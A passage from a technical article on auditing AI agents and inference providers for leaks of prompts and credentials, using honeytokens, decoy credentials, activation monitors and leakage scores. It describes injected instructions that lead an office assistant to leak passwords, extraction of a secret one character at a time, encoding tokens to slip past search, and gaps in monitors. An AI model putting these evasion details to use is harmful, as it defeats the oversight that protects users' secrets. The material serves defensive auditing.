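The false alarm count may also be lower than it would be elsewhere. The paper mentions a much stricter similarity threshold, 0.95, for "safe-control policies". If this threshold applied to the negative scenarios, the system had partial information about the correct answers.

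The labels come from the design of each scenario. Two of the researchers checked the templates and some of the runs, but they did not test for influence by repeating runs without the source. This matters most for models that resist attacks. With Claude Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint found only 54.7% of the positive scenarios. Cai and colleagues attribute such drops partly to the model stopping before the action. In those cases there was no influence to find, and the recorded miss is an error in the label. The 37 of 40 for implicit flow likewise measures agreement with the intended answer, since no one measured whether removing the source changed how often the agent took the actions.

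#### Combining the record with planted tokens

Planted tokens help most with a task NeuroTaint does poorly, which is telling apart sources with similar content. Two documents about visiting the office will get similar scores for meaning, but an auditor can distinguish them by planting a different desk number in each. A made-up number also rules out general knowledge as the source. NeuroTaint's own token step found all 15 scenarios designed for it, but these are less than a tenth of the positive scenarios.

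The system can trace text that no one marked, such as an email an attacker has already sent, even after the text is reworded or stored in memory. Unlike a search for tokens, it can also suggest that a message changed the assistant's choice of tool when none of the message's wording was repeated. This would be useful to an auditor who doesn't already know which sources to suspect.

For the office assistant, the auditor could run NeuroTaint over a month of logs and pick 20 flagged pairs of source and action, along with 20 unflagged pairs from the same kinds of task. Repeated comparison runs on all 40 would show how often the judge's predictions are correct in this office. The unflagged pairs are needed to find what the system missed, because runs on flagged pairs can only expose false alarms.

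## Tracing content that leaves the system

Comparison runs can show that a web page made the assistant send an email, but not whether the email leaked anything that should have stayed in the office. An auditor can use honeytokens to detect such leaks in two places. At the sink, the auditor searches the outgoing text for a planted string. Outside the system, the auditor waits for someone to try a fake credential or open a planted web address that appears nowhere else.

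### What a match and an alert each prove

A match at the sink shows when the content leaked and to what address. If the search runs before the mail server sends the message, the program can also hold the message back. But the match doesn't show that anyone read the content.

An outside alert shows that some person or program had the token by then, but not when the token leaked. If a login first enters the assistant's context at 9 a.m. on Monday and someone tries it at noon on Thursday, the leak happened sometime in those 75 hours.

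| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token in an outgoing email | The content left at a known time for a known address | Whether anyone read it |
| Visit to a unique web address | Some person or program had the address by then | Whether a person saw it, and how much of the surrounding text leaked |
| Attempt to use a fake credential | Someone picked the credential out of the text and tried it, or wrote a program to do so | Who did it, and when they got the credential |

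The alert usually includes the visitor's network address, which may belong to a rented server or a proxy. A person who copies the text but only reads it triggers no alert, so the number of outside alerts is a lower bound on the number of leaks.

### The Dragos study

Outside alerts don't require access to the system under test, so an auditor can use them on companies whose servers are closed to inspection. HD Moore, chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos, reports such a test on the companies that run AI models in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026).

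An inference provider runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. Many customers use a router such as OpenRouter, which offers one connection and passes each request to one of many providers. Every company that handles the request can read the whole prompt and the reply. Customers can ask for zero data retention, where the provider does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing them.

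From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that each prompt contained unique web addresses and credentials, including Amazon cloud keys. The keys worked, so a thief could log in and look around, but the accounts were empty.

The team found attackers inside at least three inference providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach went back to mid-July. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including a couple of hundred Amazon keys, and tried some of the keys within hours. *Dragos* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the thieves used the keys to list stored files, search for more secrets, create their own users and switch on AI models. They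 made tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's services, a count that reflects their activity more than the amount leaked. At the other two providers, the stolen prompts included some that Dragos had marked for zero retention.

The tokens show only that the attackers stole Dragos's own requests. Dragos concluded that they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers handled both together. That seems right, because attackers who took every Dragos request in a given period were probably not choosing which requests to copy.

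Other prompts leaked without any break-in. One online marketplace sends each request to whichever reseller offers the lowest price. According to Cornelißen, some sellers offered models cheaply and logged the requests. People on home internet connections then opened the planted addresses in a browser and typed the planted passwords into Dragos's test servers by hand. A different router was secretly sending part of its traffic to the same marketplace, so sellers its customers had never heard of could read their prompts.

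The most frequent leak involved a Chinese AI lab whose systems opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. Dragos's write-up did not name the lab, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Dragos identified it as MiniMax. These results give no sign that the privacy setting helped, though the higher rate among marked prompts does not mean that it caused more leaks, since those prompts may have taken different routes or gone out at different times.

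#### How the tokens identified the route

A unique token identifies the request it came from. The sender's records then give the time, the model, the company that received the request and its privacy setting. If several companies handled the request, the auditor can't tell from one token which of them leaked it and has to compare requests whose routes overlap.

*OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) summarises an email in which OpenRouter described its MiniMax tests to customers. Someone opened the planted addresses whether the prompt went to MiniMax directly or through Atlas Cloud, Novita or StreamLake, which had all told OpenRouter that they passed MiniMax requests on to MiniMax. With one exception, the same tests on these three companies using other models drew no visits. If one of the three had been leaking its traffic, its other models should have shown visits too,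 so the common factor was MiniMax.

Timing and content can further narrow down how material left the system. In the largest breach, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. These never reached the model servers, so the attacker had access near the point where requests arrived.

#### Other explanations for the visits

Chance is easy to exclude when each address is unique and hard to guess. A leak from Dragos's own records is also unlikely, because it would have exposed tokens regardless of which model received them.

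A more serious possibility is that the service opened the addresses as part of its normal work. Some AI services fetch web pages to answer a question, and a content filter might open a link to check it. Both would normally happen while the service handled the request, but the visits described in OpenRouter's email came 40 to 130 hours later. 송 cites the outlet Startup Fortune's view that the delay looked more like someone opening stored text than a live filter.

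The delay is good evidence that someone stored the addresses, but much weaker evidence that a person opened them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports MiniMax's explanation of 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Such a system could easily take days to work through a backlog. Automatic opening would also explain why nobody used the Amazon keys in those prompts, whereas thieves at the largest breached provider tried some of theirs within hours.

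The explanation does not clear MiniMax on retention, because the company accepts that the affected requests included some that OpenRouter had identified as zero-retention. MiniMax says it has turned off the mechanism on the routes it has confirmed, deleted the saved addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or replies had reached third parties. An auditor could test whether the mechanism is off by sending new tokens along the same routes and waiting at least a week for visits.

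Another of Dragos's alerts is harder to attribute to a scanner alone. Cornelißen describes an address that appeared in a company chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace messaging service, 24 days after the request. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Chat programs can open links automatically to show a preview, but someone or something still had to put the link in the chat. A large US provider also made a delayed visit, opening an address more than two months after a single request to its search service.

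#### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026) that it had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). It withdrew the status from some of them as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of endpoints that leaked. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. The company notified all potentially affected customers and is adapting Dragos's method to run the tests continuously.

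By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed, and neither company has confirmed that they are the three with attackers inside. Some providers published their own accounts. Phala reported that an attacker took over a server and, from 21 October to 8 November, could read requests to one model as the server processed them. Novita blamed a routing error that sent more requests to MiniMax than customers had intended.

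These accounts show two ways a retention setting can fail to protect content. An attacker can read requests during processing even if no one stores them, and the first company's promise does not bind the next company that handles the request. Everything in the office assistant's context has therefore already gone to at least one outside company before the assistant sends any email.

### Decoy credentials inside the context

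Chauhan and Revankar try to detect credential leaks at the agent itself. Their prototype combines decoy credentials, a monitor that reads the model's internal calculations, and a leakage score that adds up over a conversation.

The decoy generator DP-HONEY handles each credential format, such as one company's API keys, separately. It counts how often each character follows each other character in a collection of real credentials, adds random noise to the counts to protect those credentials, and uses the noisy counts to generate new strings. With a privacy setting of ε, adding or removing one credential changes the probability of any given table of noisy counts by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.11 for ε = 0.1.

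This guarantee concerns the real credentials, not the quality of the decoys. A model of neighbouring characters can reproduce which characters tend to occur together, but not a checksum that depends on the whole string. Chauhan and Revankar therefore test the decoys separately, with format checks, character statistics and a small neural network trained to tell them from real credentials.

The text detector also needs a threshold, because it gives each output a score and someone has to decide what score counts as a leak. Chauhan and Revankar set it from harmless outputs, using a method called split conformal calibration. In its standard form:

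1. Run the detector on n harmless outputs and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
2. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate α.
3. Set the threshold at the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 999 harmless outputs and α = 1%, the threshold is the 990th lowest score. A new harmless output is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of scoring above the threshold. This holds only if new outputs resemble the ones used for calibration, so the guarantee no longer applies if the assistant switches from arranging meetings to sending invoices full of long reference numbers.

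In the test, the detector found every leak and raised no false alarms, with or without calibration. Calibration raised coverage from 98.4% to 99.8%, above the 99% target, without anyone having to tune a threshold by hand. Perfect detection scores on a small set of scenarios still leave plenty of room for error. If a detector catches 30 leaks out of 30, for example, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%.

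#### How many decoys are enough

Chauhan and Revankar's formula for the chance of detection multiplies two probabilities. If an attacker gets one credential at random from a context with m real ones and k decoys, it is a decoy with probability k/(m + k). A detector with miss rate b then catches it with probability 1 − b, so

chance of detection = k/(m + k) × (1 − b).

If an agent leaks one login at random from a set of two real logins and eight decoys, and the detector misses 5% of leaked decoys, the chance of detecting the leak is 8/10 × 0.95, or 76%. Only the leaked decoy can trigger the detector, so adding decoys helps only by making it more likely that the leaked login is a decoy. The formula 1 − b^k, where b is the miss rate and k is the number of decoys, is wrong here because it treats every decoy as another chance of detection.

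Each extra decoy helps less than the one before. Reaching 90% in this example takes 36 decoys, and the chance never exceeds 95% however many are added. Moving real credentials out of the model's context works better. If none remain there (m = 0), any credential that leaks is a decoy, and even one decoy gives a 95% chance.

If the attacker takes two credentials at random from the same ten, the chance that both are real is 1 in 45. The chance of detection rises to about 96% if the detector's misses are independent, or to about 93% if the attacker encodes both credentials in the same way and the detector misses both or neither.

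The formula's weakest assumption is that the choice is uniform, and Chauhan and Revankar call the formula a modelling assumption, not a security theorem. Attackers may recognise the decoys or find the real login from a note about which tool uses it. If such a cue leads them to the real login nine times in ten, the chance of detection drops to 9.5%. The attacker's request can also narrow the choice. An instruction to send "the database password" makes the assistant ignore mail logins. If only two of the eight decoys are database passwords and there is one real database password, the chance of detection is 2/3 × 0.95, or 63%. The auditor should therefore calculate the chance separately for each kind of credential.

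#### Reading the model's internal state

A text search misses a secret that the model has encoded or reworded. Chauhan and Revankar's monitor avoids this problem by checking the model's internal activations before the model writes anything.

The monitor reads positions at the end of the prompt, which can draw on both the credential and any malicious instruction. In most language models, each position can draw only on the text up to that point. If the credential comes before the instruction, the values the model computes at the credential are the same with or without the instruction, so a monitor reading there could not detect it.

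In each layer of the model's final quarter, the monitor measures how far these numbers are from their average on harmless prompts, scaling each distance by the number's usual variation. A small neural network turns the distances into an alarm. On Qwen 7B, an open-weight model, the monitor scored 0.998 out of 1 for separation and raised false alarms on 1.5% of harmless prompts. A detector that compared the meaning of the output with known leaks scored 0.90.

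The test asked the monitor to separate prompts that seek credentials from harmless ones, so its high score may partly reflect an ability to recognise what an attack looks like, whether or not the model would have complied. The researchers also knew where the credentials were, because they had put them there. An auditor would need access to the model's internals, which most companies that sell access to closed models do not give.

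### Leaks spread over many turns

An attacker can ask for a password one character at a time. No single reply then contains a recognisable fragment of the password, so a search for the token finds nothing.

Chauhan and Revankar's running leakage score, called NIMBUS, tries to add up these small losses. After each reply, a trained model compares how well the reply fits the real secret and 16 alternatives. If p is the share of the total weight that it gives to the real secret, the score for that turn is

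log2(17 × p) bits.

A reply that reveals nothing about the secret should give p = 1/17 and a score of zero. A reply that fits only the real secret gives p = 1 and the maximum score, about 4.09 bits. The program adds up the scores and blocks the conversation when the total reaches a budget, which was 10 bits in the main test. Two turns can contribute at most 8.2 bits, so blocking a conversation takes at least three turns. Catching an attacker who gets the whole password in one reply requires another method.

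The score was tested on 50 synthetic conversations of 20 turns, each with four to eight attempts to extract part of a secret. It detected 45, on average at turn nine, and blocked no harmless conversations. A search for honeytokens detected three, and a search for the exact secret detected none. With only 50 conversations, the 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 78% to 97%. In the five conversations the score missed, the attempts came early and ended before the total reached the budget.

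The budget also covers only one conversation, so an attacker could reset the total by starting a new one. An auditor who adapts the idea to email should keep a running total for each recipient across sessions. The score is only an estimate, so more may have leaked than it indicates.

| Part of the prototype | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Decoys and text detector | Every leak found, no false alarms | Small set of scenarios |
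| Activation monitor | 0.998 separation, 1.5% false alarms | Needs the model's internals |
| Running score | 45 of 50 conversations detected | Small synthetic test written by the same team |
| All three, on single-turn attacks | 94% detected, 1.8% false alarms | Excludes credentials in tool-call arguments |

On those single-turn attacks, the search for decoys detected only 30% on its own, with no false alarms. This shows how much a plain text search can miss, but the figure does not give the miss rate b in the formula, because many of the attacks would never produce a clean copy of a decoy.

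The last limit in the table matters a good deal for an office assistant. An agent calls a tool by filling in a structured form, and the prototype did not check those forms. Sending an email is a tool call, with fields for the recipient, subject and body. Chauhan and Revankar recommend applying the same checks to the completed form before the program runs the tool.

### Messages between agents, memory and logs

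Private information can reach someone who should not have it even when the assistant's final email contains none of it. The assistant might give the travel agent a client's full record when the booking needs only a name and dates. It might save the record in memory, where a later session can retrieve it for a different user. The surrounding program might also copy the whole context into an error log that an outside contractor reads.

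Together AI, an inference provider, disclosed in November that an AI coding agent had put an access key into a public code repository. Someone used the key to download samples of customers' prompts from a private store and searched them for credentials. Cornelißen notes that most of the affected requests came from four days in June and July. Auditing the replies those customers received would have revealed nothing wrong, but a fake credential in a stored prompt could have raised an alert if the thief tried it.

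A good execution log is probably enough to trace most transfers through memory or another agent, since NeuroTaint found 28 of the 30 in the 2026 benchmark by Cai and colleagues. That result does not measure how often agents leak, because the researchers built a transfer into each of the 30 scenarios.

An auditor can measure the frequency in their own system by searching every channel for the same token. Suppose the auditor puts a decoy client number in 100 booking tasks that do not need it, with these invented results:

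| Where the number appears | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Final email | 3 |
| Message to the travel agent | 22 |
| Memory note | 15 |
| Error log | 30 |
| At least one of these | 46 |

An audit of only the final emails would give a leak rate of 3%, but the number went somewhere it was not needed in 46% of tasks. The last row is smaller than the sum of the others because one task can leak through several channels. The auditor should report each channel separately because a copy in a log that only two administrators can open is less serious than a copy in an email to a client.

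If someone later uses a token outside the system, the auditor also needs to know which agent it came from. This is unclear when the assistant has passed a decoy login to the travel agent, because both have copies. The canary trap, an old technique, solves this by giving each holder a different version. A small program between the two agents replaces the login in each message with a new one and records the change. If someone tries the original login, it leaked before the hand-over or from the assistant's side afterwards. If someone tries the replacement, it leaked from the message or from the travel agent's side. The program can also replace the login when the assistant writes to memory, so that the memory store has its own version.

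### Auditing the assistant's outgoing email

The auditor begins with a test copy of the assistant that sends all its mail to an address the auditor controls. Each run gets a new decoy client record containing a random reference, a login to an empty account and a unique web address. The auditor searches for the reference at the sink, and any use of the login or web address triggers an outside alert.

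The search program sits between the assistant and the mail server, where it can read the completed form for each message, including copied recipients, the subject line and attachments. It should decode the text before searching so that an encoded token still matches. Dreadnode's *Honeytoken Probing (RCE & Data Exfil)*, the documentation for a tool that tests AI agents, describes doing this for common encodings such as base64 and hexadecimal. The program would miss a token if the assistant were instructed to use an encoding the program can't decode, such as replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet.

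The search program does not need to store the tokens. Dreadnode lets a customer register only a hash of a decoy, a fingerprint from which nobody can practically recover a long random string. To find a match, a program hashes every run of characters as long as the token and compares each result with the registered hash. Checking a 2,000-character email for a 16-character token takes 1,985 hashes, which a computer can calculate almost instantly. This method finds only exact copies, because changing one character of a token produces a completely different hash.

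To catch tokens that leak in pieces, the auditor can search for fragments, provided the search covers only tokens that reached the context in that run. A 16-character token from a 32-symbol alphabet contains 11 six-character fragments. In a 2,000-character email, treated as random text, the chance of matching any of them by accident is about 11 × 2,000 / 32^6, or 1 in 49,000. Searching for fragments of 1,000 tokens would produce an expected one accidental match in about every 49 such emails.

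#### When a decoy login fires without a matching email

Suppose the search finds nothing in any outgoing message, but two days later someone tries a decoy login. The assistant may have leaked the login in a form the search did not detect, or through another sink, such as a web address it requested. Given the Dragos study, the auditor also has to consider the companies that handled the prompt as possible sources of the leak. An intruder may also have read the mailbox without involving the assistant.

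Comparing tokens with overlapping routes can separate these possibilities, as it did for MiniMax:

| Where the auditor puts the logins | What an attempt to use one points to |
|---|---|
| A mail folder that no test task opens | Someone with access to the mailbox |
| Prompts sent straight to the model, with no tools | The model provider or another company on the route |
| Messages that the assistant reads during ordinary tasks | Either of those, or the assistant's own output |

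The auditor should check the context log to confirm that the logins in the unopened folder did not appear in the prompts. The prompts with no tools should use the same router, model and privacy settings as the assistant's prompts.

Suppose the auditor plants 200 logins in each of three places: the messages used in ordinary tasks, an unopened mail folder, and prompts given to the assistant with no tools. Someone then tries six of the logins, all from the ordinary tasks. A mailbox intruder could just as easily have taken logins from the unopened folder, and a company on the route could just as easily have taken them from the prompts with no tools. If the assistant's output made no difference, each of the six would have had about a one-in-two chance of coming from the ordinary tasks, and the chance of all six doing so would be about 1 in 64. The assistant's output is therefore the likelier source.

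That calculation treats the six as separate events, but a single theft could cause more than one of them. In the largest breach that Dragos found, the attackers took everything in a few short periods. If the auditor ran all the ordinary tasks on Monday and sent the other prompts on Tuesday, a theft at the provider on Monday would look exactly like a leak by the assistant. The auditor can prevent this by mixing the ordinary tasks and the other prompts over the same hours.

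## False alarms and how to count them

Tracing a token's route is useful only if the alert reflects a real event. Most descriptions of honeytokens assume it does, because nobody has a reason to touch one. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its first guidance on decoys in September 2026. According to *CISA promotes a fresh way to deter cyberattackers* (Starks, 2026), the guidance states that any interaction with a honeytoken "strongly suggests malicious or otherwise unauthorized activity". Weinberg goes further and calls any interaction with a genuine decoy "an unambiguous policy violation". *CISA wants critical infrastructure orgs and smaller security teams to start using cyber decoys* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the guidance also says an effective tripwire should be distinct from normal behaviour. An auditor has to measure whether a given decoy meets that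 condition.

Counting false alarms starts with a written statement of what each token is meant to detect. If the auditor planted a decoy payroll file to find out whether the assistant opens files outside its task, an alert set off by a backup program is a false alarm, even though the program did open the file.

### Decoy documents on real computers

The best measurements come from two user studies at Columbia University, first published in *Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (2011). *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) describes them in full. In the first study, 52 computer science students planted fake tax forms, medical records and similar documents on their own computers, choosing the folders and filenames themselves. One student named a decoy TaxReturnSylvia.pdf because he knew nobody called Sylvia and would recognise the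 file as fake.

For about a week, a sensor raised an alert whenever any program read, copied or zipped a decoy. The analysis left out the first hour, when students were still arranging the files, and counted all later touches as accidental. The last two columns are calculated from the reported counts.

| Decoys per student | Students | Accidental touches | Touches per student | Touches per 100 decoys |
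|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13 | 2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 13 | 6 | 0.46 | 2.3 |
| 30 | 13 | 9 | 0.69 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 13 | 24 | 1.85 | 4.6 |

These students set off 41 false alarms, even though they had planted the decoys days earlier and knew which files were fake. Ben Salem considers the average of less than one false alarm per person per week very encouraging. That rate may be tolerable on a single computer, but it would produce about 460 false alarms a week in a company of 1,000 people with 20 decoys each.

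The thesis also concludes that false alarms grow faster than the number of decoys. That conclusion depends heavily on one student, who caused nine of the 24 touches in the last group. Without that student, the group's rate falls to 3.1 touches per 100 decoys, and with groups this small, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance.

The number of accidental touches depended heavily on where the decoy was placed. Only 15 of the 40 most popular locations had any. The Downloads folder had the most, with nine, but one student caused eight of them. The music folder came second, probably because media players scanned it for new songs. Unlike the computer's owner, a media player could not recognise a decoy, and neither can an AI agent.

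#### Catching intruders

The second study measured detection. Forty volunteers played intruders searching for valuable information on a lab computer with more than 100,000 files. They did not know that it might contain decoys. All 40 touched at least one decoy within ten minutes, and 27 did so within two. With only 40 people, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Intruders went undetected for an average of 3.6 minutes with ten decoys, 1.2 minutes with 20, and 1.3 minutes with 40. Going from 20 decoys to 40 therefore did not speed up detection, and in the first study 40 decoys came with four times as many accidental touches as 20. Ben Salem recommends 20 as the best compromise.

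Two studies suggest that a decoy can be easy for intruders to find without causing many false alarms, provided it is somewhere the owner rarely goes. Intruders favoured visible decoys. About 88% of their touches came from browsing through folders, and they opened a medical test result on the desktop more often than payment receipts elsewhere, although they were mostly after financial information. One location caught 28 intruders and had no accidental touches in the first study, while four others caused several false alarms and caught nobody. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different computers.

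An auditor can record alerts separately for each location, then move decoys that trigger alerts during ordinary tasks but never during deliberate tests. The auditor needs to run another round of tasks with the new arrangement, because some locations will have produced few or no alerts in the first round by chance.

#### Using more than one signal

The number of touches also matters. On a computer with 30 decoys, volunteers acting as malicious intruders averaged nine touches each, while those with a harmless reason to use it averaged almost none. A single alert could be accidental, but it would be hard to explain nine in a few minutes as accidents.

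Ben Salem also combined the decoys with a profile of how each user normally searches for files. The combined sensor ignored normal searching and raised an alarm for very unusual searching. For searching between those extremes, it raised an alarm only if the user had also touched decoys more often than their past accidental touches would predict. The profile alone wrongly flagged 1.12% of the two-minute periods of normal use. Adding the decoys kept detection at 99.94% and cut the false alarm rate to 0.77%, which is still one false alarm every 4 hours and 20 minutes of use.

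Later researchers placed decoys differently and tested them on different people. In *Fox in the trap*, Voris, Jermyn and colleagues (2015) used software to deploy the decoy documents automatically. In *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, Berdychowski exposed a server with decoys to real attackers on the internet and concluded that decoys can be a useful addition to ordinary intrusion detection. Such an experiment is more realistic than one with student volunteers, but it can't measure how often staff touch decoys during their own work.

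### Benign triggers in an agent system

Many programs, including media players, open files that no user chose to open. In ITPro's *How to use cyber-deception in your security strategy*, the chief executive of Tracebit warns that an organisation's own automated systems can cause false alarms unless someone tunes the decoys carefully. Agents add further causes of false alarms, most of which resemble things that already happen on ordinary networks.

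| On a network | In an agent system | Evidence that it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| A backup copies every file | A program copies the context, token included, into a log that another agent reads | The same token appears in an earlier request |
| An indexer reads files to make them searchable | A broad search for "client" opens the decoy along with everything else | The search tool opened many neighbouring files at once |
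| A virus scanner opens each new file | A security agent checks shared folders for hidden instructions | The access came from that agent's account during a planned scan |
| A scanner for exposed passwords finds a decoy login | A coding agent runs a test fixture (sample data for testing software) into which someone has copied a decoy key | The key is in the test files, and the attempt came from the test machine |
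| A curious employee opens an odd file | A user asks for a summary of a whole folder | The request covers the folder that holds the decoy |

The last row is the hardest to classify. If the user asks the assistant to summarise everything in the wiki's finance section and the payroll folder is in that section, opening the decoy is part of the task. The same access would be out of scope in a task about meeting dates. The auditor should therefore judge scope separately for each request.

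An auditor can stop a program's false alarms by ignoring all its accesses. The sensor in the Columbia studies had a list of programs to exclude. For an agent, this can leave a serious gap in monitoring, because a hidden instruction that makes the assistant search for payroll logins would use the same search tool as an innocent request. A narrower exception is safer, such as one account running one planned scan, and the auditor should still log the accesses it covers. Some accesses happen only once, so the auditor can trigger them in advance. Ben Salem had the lab computer's search tools index the decoys before the intruders arrived, so that the first scan could not be mistaken for an intrusion.

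A single event can also trigger several alerts. *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a tool that checks an agent's prompts for honeytokens. When a subagent (an agent that handles part of another agent's task) reads a token, the tool's error message includes that token by default. If the parent agent puts the error in its next prompt, the token triggers the tool again. The auditor should group alerts that trace back to the same reading and count them as one event.

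Suppose the auditor runs 5,000 ordinary tasks through a test copy that contains no hostile text, and gets 40 alerts. Grouping alerts that came from the same event leaves 25 events, of which 15 came from folder summaries, six from a security agent and four from copied logs. The benign trigger rate is 25/5,000, or 0.5%. The auditor then moves the decoy out of the folders that people often summarise and adds an exception for the security agent's planned scan. If 5,000 new tasks produce only four events, all from copied logs, the rate falls to 0.08%.

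### Alarms that someone causes on purpose

An attacker may set off alarms without stealing anything, either to waste the defenders' time or to make them ignore the next alert. Researchers have studied this problem closely for honeywords (decoy passwords), because anyone who can guess one can set off a false alarm.

*The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (Huang, Bauer and Reiter, 2023) compares 22 ways of generating honeywords against two attackers. The first knows one user's real password and how the decoys were generated, but has not stolen the database, and gets 1,000 guesses to trigger a false alarm. The second has stolen the database, knows passwords the same user chose for other sites, and tries to pick out the real password without triggering an alarm. Each time the second attacker succeeds, it counts as a missed detection.

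If the decoys resemble the real password, the first attacker can guess them by making small changes to it, but if they don't, the second attacker can pick out the real password by looking for the one most like the user's others. The second attack is much easier when people reuse passwords, and in a collection of leaked passwords covering about 196 million people, nearly half had used the same password more than once.

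| | 19 honeywords per user | 99 honeywords per user |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest miss rate of any method | 54% | 47% |
| Chance of a deliberate false alarm, all methods | More than 27% | More than 34% |
| Miss rate once false alarms are near zero | More than 81% | More than 72% |

With 19 honeywords, an ideal method would miss 5% of thefts and have almost no false alarms. The method with the lowest miss rate still missed 54% of thefts, and the first attacker could cause a false alarm against it about 89% of the time. The false alarm figures may be too low, because Huang and colleagues cite a recommendation that accounts should withstand a million targeted guesses. On about 43% of accounts, a password on the stolen list exactly matched one the user had elsewhere, which made the thief's task especially easy. Even the best method missed at least 93% of thefts on those accounts.

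Adding more decoys reduced misses a little and increased false alarms more. The site can instead raise an alarm only after someone has entered two or more different honeywords. This makes false alarms harder to cause, but it gives a thief extra guesses, which is why misses are so high in the last row of the table.

Another design, which Huang and colleagues attribute to Wang and Reiter, lets the site directly control the false alarm rate. It uses Bernoulli selection, in which each possible password independently becomes a honeyword with a fixed probability. If that probability is one in a million, 1,000 guesses have about a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, however much the attacker knows about the user. But a lower probability also leaves fewer plausible decoys to fool a thief.

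#### Guessing an agent's tokens

Nobody can guess a 16-character random token, so the problem mainly concerns decoys chosen to look ordinary. Suppose client numbers run from 1 to 10,000 and the auditor has reserved 20 of them at random as decoys. An outsider writes to the office assistant asking about 500 different numbers, and the assistant looks each one up. Each decoy has a 95% chance of not being among the 500, so the chance of at least one alert is

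1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

The outsider hasn't broken into anything. Requiring two different decoys before raising an alarm reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 26%, but a thief who steals a single record goes unnoticed. A better solution is to put a long random reference in each decoy record and treat only that reference as evidence that someone obtained the record. An alert on the client number alone means only that someone asked about it.

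The visitor rule has the same weakness. With 90 possible desk numbers, someone could send the assistant 90 messages, each naming a different desk, and one would match. The auditor can detect this by checking which item in the context first contained the number. That check also helps when someone has seen a random token and pasted it into an email. If an organisation uses the tool that Pogorelec describes, an attacker who obtains a token could use it to block the organisation's requests.

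### Tokens the model already knows

An agent may also output a token that its model learned in training, even if nobody planted, guessed or pasted the token during the current run. This can happen if an auditor put the token on a public web page and a company later trained the model on that page. Researchers who study memorisation deliberately plant strings in training data to find out how much a model has retained.

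Carlini and colleagues introduced the standard measure, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer* (2018). It compares the planted string with all the others that could have been in its place:

1. Choose a fixed format, such as "the door code is" followed by six random digits.
2. Insert one randomly chosen code into the training data and train the model.
3. Calculate how likely the trained model considers each possible code, and rank them from most to least likely.
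4. If the inserted code has rank r among Y possible codes, its exposure is log2(Y) − log2(r).

There are a million six-digit codes, so the highest possible exposure is about 19.9 bits. A code ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 10 bits, and one ranked 500,000th has 1 bit. If the model had learned nothing about the code, every rank would be equally likely, and the chance of an exposure of at least k bits would be at most 1 in 2^k. An exposure of 10 bits or more would then occur by luck about once in a thousand tests. The researchers also applied the method to Google's Smart Compose, a commercial writing tool whose model was trained on billions of sequences.

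*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses exposure to study fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. It also checks whether the model writes the secret. Exposure is more sensitive, since a model can give the secret a slightly higher probability without ever producing it. The writing test matters more for false alarms, because an alert requires the token to appear.

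The number of alternatives limits exposure. With 90 desk numbers, the maximum is only 6.5 bits, and a model that doesn't know the right number would still rank it first once in 90 tests on average. Measuring exposure also requires the model's probabilities for particular strings, which many commercial services do not provide. An auditor without them can run the task many times without the token in the context and count how often the token still appears.

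#### Fresh tokens and a comparison set

Using a new token for each run removes most of this problem. A random string generated this morning cannot be in the training data of a model finished last month. Auditors can also recognize a token carried over in memory, because the date in its registry entry shows that it came from an earlier test.

To estimate how many of the remaining matches are false alarms, the auditor needs a set of tokens that nobody planted. The auditor generates 2,000 tokens by the same method, plants 1,000 chosen at random, and searches the output for all 2,000. Suppose 30 planted tokens and 12 unplanted ones turn up. About 12 of the planted tokens would probably have turned up without being planted, so about 18 of the 30 matches are probably due to planting.

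If none of the unplanted tokens appears, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate of such matches is below about 0.3%. Up to three of the 30 matches could still have another cause. The calculation is most useful for short codes and plausible facts. With long random strings, even one unplanted match almost certainly means that the token list has leaked or the search is faulty.

The comparison set cannot measure the benign triggers described earlier, such as a backup program opening a decoy, because there is no decoy to open. To measure those, the auditor still has to run ordinary tasks with the tokens in place.

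### Base rates and the value of an alert

The share of clean runs that trigger an alarm is different from the share of alarms that are false. The second also depends on how often real incidents occur. Precision is the share of alarms that are real:

precision = real incidents detected / (real incidents detected + false alarms).

Suppose a company runs agents 100,000 times a day. Five runs contain a real incident, and the tokens detect 80% of incidents, or four a day on average. The other 99,995 runs are clean. If 0.1% of them trigger a token for a benign reason, there are about 100 false alarms. Precision is then 4/104, or about 4%, although 99.9% of clean runs raise no alarm.

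| Benign trigger rate | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 29% |
| 0.004% | 4 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 80% |

The 0.08% rate in the earlier office example looked good after a round of corrections, but at this company it would still mean about 20 false alarms for every real one.

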